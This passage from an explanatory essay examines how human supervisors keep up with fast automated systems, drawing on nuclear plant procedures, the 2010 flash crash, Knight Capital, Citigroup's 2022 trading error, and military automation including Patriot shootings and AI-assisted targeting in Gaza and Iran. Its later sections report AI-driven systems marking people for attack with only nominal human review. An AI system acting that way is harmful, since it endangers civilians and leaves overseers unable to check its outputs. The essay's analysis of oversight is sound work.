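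The American numbers appear to have a stronger empirical basis than the British one, but outsiders have found this hard to check. Lee and colleagues trace them to simulator measurements by industry, with the times set at the 95% level. According to an early report published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the drafters knew they lacked adequate data but thought designers needed guidelines anyway. In 1995 the NRC's advisers recommended against using the standard to settle the question, because its technical basis was not available for review. They repeated the concern in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 2000). The scope of the current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (American Nuclear Society, 2019), includes methods for calculating and validating the time needed for manual actions.

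The NRC eventually closed the question without adding any requirement, relying on better training and emergency procedures. NRC's *Item B-17* assumes that trained operators would fail at 1 in 100 actions in the stressful early period and 1 in 1,000 later on, compared with 1 in 10,000 for automatic controls. It describes the uncertainties as very large. If these figures are even roughly right, time makes people much more reliable, but still less reliable than a simple automatic control.

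Time limits in written procedures can also stop matching what people can do. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a change at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. After a small leak of coolant, operators had to switch the emergency cooling to a different water supply, which took more than ten manual actions. The plant's owner changed the procedure, which left them 11.3 minutes, or about a minute per action. The NRC found too little evidence that they could finish in time if a particular valve failed to close. The plant's training simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, and the owner's analysis had not allowed for plausible human errors.

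### Stopping and deciding

A nuclear operator gets 30 minutes and a driver gets a few seconds largely because the operator has more to work out. The driver mainly needs to know that something is wrong and that braking or steering will help. The operator has to find out which of many possible faults has occurred, and the wrong action could make it worse.

ONR accepts that a crane driver may respond to an alarm in less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already engaged in the task, there are few possible faults, and the right response is always to stop the crane. A stop like this can take seconds because the person doesn't have to diagnose the fault first. But it works only if stopping is safe and the person gets a clear signal in time.

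Making an informed decision about whether an arrangement is safe can take far longer than half an hour. At the Prairie Island nuclear plant in Minnesota, a review in June 1995 raised doubts about whether an emergency pipe could supply enough cooling water after an earthquake. A test in November confirmed that the flow was too low. The owner's interim solution was to have operators shut off some of the demand for water by hand. To give them time, the owner assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would keep supplying water for at least an hour after one. The NRC objected, partly because nobody had previously evaluated the canal for this purpose, and took enforcement action.

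If the process can safely wait, it makes sense to stop a fast loop first and investigate afterwards. Only the stop then has to meet the short deadline, and the supervisor can take hours or days to decide whether to restart. Where stopping is itself dangerous, as it may be for a car on a motorway, the supervisor needs to understand the situation well enough to choose a response before the deadline.

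### Do supervisors lose their skills?

Take-over experiments test people who still know how to do the task. The World Economic Forum's 2026 opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that supervisors will become less skilled as AI systems improve, because they keep their skills through practice and a capable system takes that practice away. They would then be less able to catch the system's remaining mistakes. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing that a clause is missing.

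Bainbridge made much the same argument about industrial plant operators in 1983. If this argument is right, supervisors will need more time to understand and decide as the years pass, even if the machine gets no faster, and they will become unable to recognise some mistakes however long they have.

The World Economic Forum article offers little direct evidence that people are losing skills. It cites the rise of AI scores on a set of doctoral-level science questions from 39% in 2023 to about 94% in 2026, compared with roughly 65% for human experts, but that rise is not evidence that people have got worse. It also cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors in around 55% of cases where they could have caught the automation's mistake by checking. Those pilots trusted the automation too much, which is a different problem from having lost the skill to fly. The article's example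 of a lawyer is hypothetical, and the article acknowledges that Anthropic, whose usage data it cites, declines to predict widespread loss of skills.

The experiment by Endsley and Kiris doesn't settle the matter either. They list loss of skill as one possible cause of the out-of-the-loop problem, but attribute the lower awareness they measured to passive processing. The two causes call for different remedies. A person who has only lost track of the situation can recover if the machine stops and waits, but one who no longer knows how to do the work needs regular practice without the machine, which the article recommends, before the emergency.

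## What happened when automated trading outran its supervisors?

The response times and alarm limits that engineers use come mostly from simulators and professional experience. Financial markets provide records of real failures, and investigators can compare the time stamp on each order with what staff were doing at that moment. The three main cases are a market-wide crash in 2010, a faulty program at an American broker in 2012 and a typing error at a London bank in 2022. Regulators investigated these cases because they went badly, so they don't show how often people step in successfully.

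### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered almost all of the loss in the next 15 minutes. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the two federal agencies that regulate futures and securities, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's main findings at length and adds an analysis of the trading records.

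The trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth about $50,000 at the time, and all trading in it takes place on an electronic exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. In New York time, events went as follows:

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | With prices already falling and buyers thinning out, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
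| From 2:32 | At first, fast trading firms and longer-term buyers took the contracts. Other traders bought E-Minis and sold the matching shares, which passed the selling on to the stock market |
| About 2:42 | A steep fall began, and the E-Mini lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds |
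| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, prices steadied, and the E-Mini soon began to recover |
| 3:08 | The E-Mini was nearly back to its level before the drop |

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. The price fell much faster toward the end. According to testimony by CME Group, it dropped 12.75 points in about half a second as several participants sold a combined 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally 0.25 points, widened to 6.5.

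That drop triggered the pause. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a given level. One sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and set off a chain of sales. When a chain of stop orders would carry the E-Mini's price outside a preset range of six points, the exchange's software halts all trades for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

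Individual shares recovered later than the E-Mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. According to a CME Group account, the New York Stock Exchange restricted trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, and orders then moved to other venues that possibly had even fewer buyers. Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-Mini had reopened.

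### Why the program sold faster as the market worsened

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or how soon it finished. Linking sales to volume often makes sense because a busy market can usually absorb more. But volume measures how often contracts change hands, which may have little to do with how many people want to keep them. If a fast trading firm buys a contract and resells it seconds later, the resale adds to the volume even though no lasting buyer has appeared.

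Many of the fund's contracts must have been passed on in this way. Kirilenko and colleagues found that short-term traders in the E-Mini together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, while the program sold 35,000.

A simple model shows how the program could have responded to trading that it had caused itself. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands *k* times within a minute. Then

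sales next minute = 0.09 × (other trading + *k* × sales this minute).

If other trading runs at 10,000 contracts a minute and each contract the program sells changes hands once, the program's sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. If each changes hands five times, they settle at about 1,640. Above 11 times, sales grow without limit. These numbers are invented, and real trading also rose for other reasons, such as panic. But any burst of trading, including panic selling, makes a program like this sell more.

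A human seller would probably have slowed down as the price fell, but the program had no price condition to make it do so. If it kept to its 9% target, about 390,000 contracts changed hands in those 13 minutes, or about 30,000 a minute.

### The dispute over causes

The official account attributes the crash to a nervous market and one very large, badly designed sale. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said "there was no one culprit". Others have looked for a single culprit, mainly among the fast trading firms and in the orders of a trader working from a bedroom in London.

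Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identify the account behind every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. This relationship changed during the crash for slower market makers but not for the fast firms, which is evidence against the idea that the fast firms switched to a destructive strategy. They may still have contributed to the crash, since trading that is harmless on a calm day may do damage when buyers are scarce. On the three earlier days, these firms had tended to buy just before prices rose, and they took a disproportionate share of the last contracts on offer at the old price.

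The study also isn't an independent check on the official account, because that account drew on an early version of it. One outside critic, the data company Nanex, argued that the fund's program never sold aggressively and only posted offers for others to accept. In response, Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund's own trading data and found that about half of its orders were to sell at whatever price the market offered.

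In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing". He had allegedly placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them, to make other traders think that many people wanted to sell. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the accusation with every recorded order, timed to the millisecond. They found many more sell orders than buy orders in the hour before the crash, but only at prices some way from the current trading price. Imbalances at that distance had little or no relation to later prices. They concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the official explanation fits the data.

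Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud later in 2016. His plea established that he had broken the law, but not that he had caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out an indirect effect, for example if some trading programs reacted to distant orders and scared off slower investors. Nobody outside the firms has seen those programs' instructions.

### Did the pause cause the recovery?

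The timing suggests that the pause helped the market recover. The CFTC and SEC (2010) dated the rebound from the pause in slides they presented that May. CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders time to place the orders that the market needed, though it runs the exchange and had an interest in saying so.

Aldrich and colleagues noticed that public reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index as the E-Mini, began to be labelled as late at almost the same moment as the pause. The reports had been arriving late since the crash started, and the rules required the label once the delay reached 90 seconds. The recovery began immediately after the labels appeared. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, and returned when the labels showed which ones were out of date. Aldrich and colleagues call the idea preliminary and allow that the pause may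 have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

There was only one crash, and the two changes came seconds apart, so the data probably can't settle the matter. The pause very likely helped, because it stopped a chain of automatic sales when almost no buy orders remained.

Even so, it is weak evidence that a short stop restores human understanding. Five seconds is less than twice the average time a driver takes to grab the wheel. Traders could see that prices were low and place buy orders without knowing why prices had collapsed, and computers may have placed some of those orders.

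### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. In 2012 a fault in its order system lasted about 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

The fault was in a router, a program that takes a customer's order (the parent) and sends smaller child orders to exchanges until the parent is filled. When Knight updated the router's eight servers for a new trading scheme, a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

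When trading opened at 9:30 a.m., orders for the new scheme therefore started Power Peg on the eighth server. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and never retested Power Peg. Without the counter, the server kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. From 212 customer orders it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares that it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own.

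The first warnings gave Knight's staff 89 minutes to find the fault before it did any damage. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Senior staff then noticed a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no alarms, and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected unmatched trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell which source each trade came from.

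Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency and no procedure for halting a malfunctioning router. Its technology team looked for the cause while the firm stayed connected to the market. At one point the team removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too and made the problem worse.

Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight. It was the agency's first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets, which had taken effect the year before the accident.

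### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business made an entry error, and the automated system carried out the entry as designed. The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. At $7,684.40 a unit, that made a basket of $444 billion.

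The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down and the software had replaced the missing price with −1. The total therefore showed as −58,000,000 instead of about $444 billion, and the trader mistook it for the figure they expected.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority reports that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader can. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and overrode them without scrolling. The soft block about the basket's total size did not show that size, because of the same missing data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the remaining value as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

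Citigroup's automatic controls removed most of the error, as the FCA's figures show:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks before the trading system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entering the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after starting to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
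| Actually sold, in parts of 283 orders | | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, and none covered the value of the whole basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block for nine years. The FCA says a block on the whole basket would have stopped the entire order.

The trading program would also have sold much more than $1.4 billion if it had worked as fast as it could. It was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day, so in nearly 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received.

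The trader noticed the mistake at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a large and growing bet against European shares instead of a bet on them rising. It took several attempts to cancel the order, and the last succeeded at 9:10:30, 13 minutes and 50 seconds after the first trades. More than ten of those minutes passed before the trader noticed the mistake, and working out what was wrong and stopping it took about three and a half. Citigroup lost $48 million.

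Other investors had even less time. An index of continental European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Anyone who sold during that dip did so before the trader looked at the risk screen.

Two other teams should have noticed sooner. The staff who normally watched the firm's own automated trades were on leave, and a desk that mainly served outside clients was covering for them. That desk received 284 alerts in six seconds and did not pass them on. When the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why, but did not at first connect the fall to a Citigroup order. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team sent an e-mail at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

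Citigroup had had problems with alerts before. According to the PRA, in May 2018 a client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same block of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff noticed the rejected purchase and resubmitted part of it, but did not see the alert for the rejected sale until the market had closed. The system listed alerts in sequence, without ranking them by size or linking the two orders. The firm lost $2.7 million. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million for the failures around the 2022 order. The PRA considered those failures more serious because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls.

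### Price jumps that last less than a second

Some market events are over before anyone can react. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. To count as a crash, a price had to tick down at least ten times in a row and fall by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. A spike had to meet the same criteria in the upward direction. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about 14 per trading day across all the stocks.

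Events shorter than about a second were much more common than longer ones and followed a different statistical pattern. Johnson and colleagues note that even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that the king is in check. They interpret the change as a shift from a market where people and machines interact to one where only machines do, with crowds of similar programs acting together.

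Their data support the count better than the interpretation, because share prices alone don't identify who traded. The crowds of programs are therefore a hypothesis. Golub, Keane and Poon, in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), blame many of these events on a type of order that lets a trader take everything available on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. A single large order of this kind could cause a crash in milliseconds, even if a person had decided to place it. Brogaard and colleagues used Nasdaq records that identify fast trading firms, and found that these firms on average traded against extreme moves in single stocks, which would dampen those moves. But they measured moves over ten seconds, so their result may not hold for the shortest events.

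No supervisor can step in during a half-second crash. People can only set limits beforehand or cancel trades afterwards, and cancellation helps only with the most extreme prices. After the 2010 crash, Nasdaq cancelled trades that were more than 60% away from earlier prices. Under such a rule, an investor who loses 0.8% in a half-second crash would have to bear the loss.

### Which human limit mattered most?

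People clearly could not have reacted fast enough to intervene in the sub-second events or in the final half-second before the E-Mini pause. Reaction speed mattered much less over the 13 minutes in which the fund's program was selling, because somebody at the fund could in principle have stopped it in seconds. But to see a reason to stop it, they would have had to realise that their own sale was driving down a market that had been falling all day. Researchers with complete trading records still disagreed about the causes years later, so it would be unfair to expect a trader to work them out in ten minutes.

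Staff at Knight noticed the trouble almost at once and spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand it. Because the system traded so fast, each minute of delay cost an average of about $10 million. If the loss built up evenly and staff had disconnected the router after five minutes, the firm would have lost about $50 million. They could have done that without knowing about Power Peg, but they needed a prepared way to stop the router and someone who knew they were allowed to use it before finding the cause.

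The interface was the main obstacle at Citigroup. The trader had the authority to cancel the order and did so within minutes of seeing an obviously wrong number. Before that, one screen had displayed a false total, another had hidden 693 warnings below the visible ones, and a third had shown the correct remaining total after the trader had clicked past everything else. The trader clicked past that screen too, which is close to nominal approval, although the correct total was there to read. Working faster would presumably not have helped, because the trader would have clicked through the same boxes sooner.

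Authority to stop trading was most limited in the 2010 crash, because no single body could halt the whole market in time. CME Group's software could halt the E-Mini but not the shares that were falling with it, and when the New York Stock Exchange restricted trading in a share, the selling moved elsewhere. CME Group has since added other automatic pauses, including *Velocity Logic*, which reacts when a price moves too far within a set time. Such a pause protects the market it covers, but if orders can move to other venues, those venues have to stop at the same time.

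## Does the pressure for speed push people out of military decisions?

Commanders have a stronger reason than brokers to take people out of fast decisions, because a broker whose software trades more slowly than its rivals' loses money, while an army that reacts more slowly than its enemy may lose soldiers or the war. In a 2017 article, *On Hyperwar*, the retired US Marine general John Allen and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, predicted that commanders would do so. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes their definition of hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Each cycle would then take almost no time.

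*When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract in the magazine FORCE, defines hyperwar the same way but adds a second feature, concurrency, meaning that many actions happen at once. Hyperwar would therefore strain both human limits, because people would have to respond faster (latency) and handle more actions at once (throughput).

The argument has four steps:

1. AI shortens the decision cycle.
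2. The side with the shorter cycle wins.
3. People are the slowest part of the cycle.
4. Rivals must therefore remove people from it, or lose to an enemy that does.

Husain makes the fullest version of this argument in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*. He imagines dividing the battlefield into thousands of small cells and constantly recalculating the balance of forces in each one. A machine could follow these calculations and act on them, but no commander could. If armies applied AI to every step of the loop, he argues, a small force of drones could always outmanoeuvre a much larger conventional force at the points that matter, and an enemy with a slower loop could not respond. Husain's company developed AI for air combat, so he had a commercial interest in this conclusion. He expects human control over most decisions to shrink, but he does not predict war without people.

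### How much time does removing people save?

A military cycle includes finding the target, moving forces into place and waiting for a weapon to arrive, as well as deciding. If the human decision takes up a share *s* of the cycle, and a machine decides *k* times as fast, then

new cycle time = old cycle time × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

Even an instant decision can save no more than the share *s*. The table uses invented but plausible times.

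| Task | Whole cycle | Human decision | Saved by an instant decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shooting down a missile | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 67% |
| Shelling a vehicle | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 25% |
| Moving a brigade | 48 hours | 3 hours | 6% |

AI may shorten other steps too, for example by searching drone video for vehicles or planning supply routes. But trucks still have to drive those routes, and choosing targets faster helps little if a force has run out of shells.

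Husain's better argument is that many decisions may be needed at the same time. He describes a convoy of trucks that could launch at least 36 Israeli-made Harop attack drones at once. If all 36 found a possible target at the same moment and one operator needed 20 seconds to judge each, the operator would need 12 minutes to judge them all, and some drones might have lost their targets by then. The army could use more operators, but it would need 36 to judge every target within 20 seconds.

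### Does the faster side win?

Boyd's work gives weak support to the claim that speed wins, because he cared most about orientation. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, the political scientist James Johnson (2022) points out that the popular four-step diagram leaves out most of Boyd's final version. In that version, culture, past experience and new information shape orientation, which affects what people observe, decide and do. If a commander misunderstands the situation, acting faster leads to more mistakes before the commander discovers the misunderstanding.

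Johnson also reports that critics consider the OODA loop too simple, hard to test and of little use beyond air combat. Defenders reply that Boyd offered it as an analogy. Either way, the loop is a way of thinking about war and can't show that the faster side usually wins.

Husain cites a 2020 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which an AI program easily beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. This is good evidence that machines can win fights that last seconds. However, the simulator gave the program exact data about both aircraft, so it did not have to identify the other aircraft. A real pilot may not know whether a dot on the radar is an enemy.

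Husain's examples from actual wars support using cheap aircraft in large numbers, but they don't show that armies win by removing the person who chooses the target. In the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, Turkish TB2 drones destroyed armour and air defences at low cost, but Husain writes that pilots controlled them, possibly from hundreds of miles away. In Ukraine, drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

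An enemy can also exploit a fast, predictable system. In June 2026 US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths. If an enemy tricks a weapon into attacking the wrong target, the weapon's speed leaves people less time to stop it.

### Does AI make human judgement less important?

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued instead, in *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2022), that AI makes good data and human judgement more valuable to armies. They treat AI as a tool for making predictions, which can include guesses about the present, such as whether a vehicle is a tank. Judgement means deciding what matters, for example how much risk to civilians is acceptable to destroy a tank. When predictions become easier to make, armies make more of them, and each one needs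 good data and somebody's judgement to be useful.

Goldfarb and Lindsay distinguish four situations:

| | Judgement is clear | Judgement is difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good data | Automation can work | Machines predict and people decide |
| Poor data | Automation is premature | People decide |

An incoming missile over open sea may belong in the top left, while a man carrying something near a school belongs in the bottom right. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to lead to long, uncertain wars rather than quick robotic ones, because enemies will attack each other's data and confuse each other's judgement.

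Johnson reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argues that machines cannot reliably understand a strategic situation because the enemy reacts and experience of earlier wars may be a poor guide to the next. He concludes that as armies rely more on AI, they will need commanders with the intuition and flexibility to deal with its unexpected results.

Supporters of hyperwar have two good replies. The first is that the limits on what machines can do keep changing. Husain complains that sceptics conclude nobody can build a capable military AI because none exists. Johnson published his article in July 2022, before militaries began using large language models to analyse intelligence, so his claims about what machines cannot do need testing against newer systems. The second is that a good decision is worthless if it comes too late. An imperfect automatic defence may save a ship while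 its captain is still considering the options.

These writers disagree partly because they address different questions. Johnson, Goldfarb and Lindsay mainly explain what armies need to fight well, whereas Allen and Husain predict what armies will do under pressure. Armies may well remove people from decisions where human judgement would have served them better.

### Do rivals have to follow?

Fear of a rival's speed already appears in official planning. Congressional Research Service (2026) reports the view of some senior US military leaders that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Yet a country can gain speed and still end up less safe. Automating a decision makes it safer only if

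chance of war × added chance of winning × cost of losing > added chance of accidental war × cost of accidental war.

Suppose a crisis has a 5% chance of leading to war, and automation raises a country's chance of winning that war by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5% of the harm of a defeat. If automation also adds one percentage point to the chance of an accidental war, it leaves the country worse off if an accidental war is more than half as bad as a defeat.

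The result changes if the rival's speed would make defeat almost certain. If automation raised the chance of winning by 60 percentage points, the gain would be 3%, and the same accident risk would be worth taking unless an accidental war were more than three times as bad as losing. These numbers are invented, but they show how the fourth step of the argument depends on the second. The pressure to remove people is strong only if speed makes a very large difference to who wins, and there is little evidence of that outside short engagements. Governments may still race to automate if they believe speed matters that much.

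### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries most about an accidental "flash war". In this scenario, which he developed in *Army of None* (2018), the automated forces of two countries react to each other and start or widen a conflict before their leaders can intervene. The name comes from the 2010 flash crash, but Scharre stresses that a stock exchange can pause trading for everyone on it, while no outside authority can stop two armies at once. Each side would have to halt its own machines and trust the other to do the same.

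In a simple model of such a spiral, each side answers an attack with *r* times as much force as it received. After *n* exchanges, the force used is *r*ⁿ times the original. If *r* is 1.5, ten exchanges multiply the force by about 58, and at five seconds per exchange, they take 50 seconds. If *r* is 0.8, ten exchanges reduce the force to about a tenth. Escalation in this model therefore depends on how strongly each side has told its machines to respond, not on how fast they respond, but speed takes away the time in which a leader could change those instructions.

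Distance also limits the speed of a physical war. Drones that are close together might exchange fire within seconds, but missiles fired between forces hundreds of kilometres apart take long enough to arrive that leaders have at least a few minutes. The idea therefore applies best where automated forces operate close together and have permission to shoot.

Nobody has recorded a flash war, and the closest evidence comes from simulation. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described a wargame, set in a future crisis in East Asia, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended. They also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising signals that the other side wants to calm things down. But this was a single game, and human players had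 to imagine how the machines would behave.

### Engagements that last seconds and campaigns that last weeks

The case for removing people is strongest in missile defence. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds, and at 900 metres a second in about 28. If the ship's own weapons need ten seconds to work, the crew have about 18 seconds to notice the faster missile, identify it and decide to fire. A well-prepared crew might manage that for one missile, but they could not judge eight arriving together.

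Navies accepted automatic firing long before modern AI. Since 1980, the US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and fire at incoming missiles by itself. People still decide when to switch it on and can switch it off, so they make their main decision before the attack.

A campaign gives people far more time. Choosing which bridges to destroy over three weeks involves thousands of decisions, but most of the bridges will still be standing the next day, so the commander can get legal advice, wait for another photograph or drop a doubtful target. An army may still choose to work faster, though it isn't physically forced to.

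Johnson argues that limiting automation to small tactical decisions will do little to contain its strategic effects, because a minor clash can have large consequences in a connected system. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents in "tightly coupled" systems, where a failure in one part quickly spreads to others. The warning is fair for automatic weapons near a tense border, where one mistaken shot may start a war, but it applies less to a gun that only fires at objects about to hit its own ship.

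### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Even defensive systems that act within a minute can kill the wrong people. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them, either automatically or on an operator's command.

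Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The battery's crew saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft should answer, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

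The board found several causes:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, covering types from around the world instead of those that Iraq might have. A Tornado descending to land matched them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.
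- The crew had trained to recognise general types of threat, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have killed the crew. They had time to press a button in one minute, but far too little to discover that the computer's criteria were too broad. Officers could have narrowed those criteria in the months before the war.

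On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, the crew received an order to ready their launchers but no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in a 2005 report. Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, all or nearly all successfully. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. If the system mistook just one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would raise about eight false alarms. A missile symbol on an operator's screen would then be about as likely to be a coalition aircraft as a real missile.

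The panel found that the identification system had worked poorly and that batteries lacked good links to other radars. It also found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. Designers had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks, which Iraq never launched. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

Husain could fairly answer that Patriot used old technology and that a better classifier might have recognised both aircraft, though only if it had the missing data. The shootings also show that having a person in the loop may achieve little. The crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to fire, but nearly everything they knew came from the computer they were supposed to check.

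### Twenty-second approvals in Gaza

The most widely discussed claim about rushed approval of AI targets involves people who had more than a minute to decide. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to an armed group. At one point in the first weeks of the war, it had reportedly marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

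One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man, and had added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. According to the investigation, the army allowed this after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding Lavender about 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, the system had wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and checking that the target was a man would have caught few of these errors.

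The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to *The Guardian*, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and check that it was lawful.

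Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. The officers spoke anonymously, and six people may not represent the whole army. The IDF's statement mainly describes its rules, and an analyst who is required to examine each target could still spend only 20 seconds on it. Neither side released records of how long approvals took.

If the officers' account is accurate, human approval was clearly nominal, and enemy speed does not explain why. One person would need about 206 hours to review 37,000 names at 20 seconds each. At 30 minutes each, the review would take 18,500 hours, which a team of 50 could finish in about 46 eight-hour days, far less time than the war lasted. A chance to strike a particular man at a known place may pass quickly, but analysts could have judged well beforehand whether he was a fighter. The pressure seems to have come from the officers' own side, since they described commanders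 who kept demanding more targets.

### AI targeting in 2026

In its 2026 war with Iran, the United States used AI at a similar scale. Its military identified about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Anthropic's chatbot, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers working in parallel could have spent longer on each. For example, 20 teams would have had almost half an hour per target. To judge the quality of the approvals, outsiders would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took and how many they rejected.

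A Pentagon official said in a statement to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. NDTV carried the statement in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* in June 2026.

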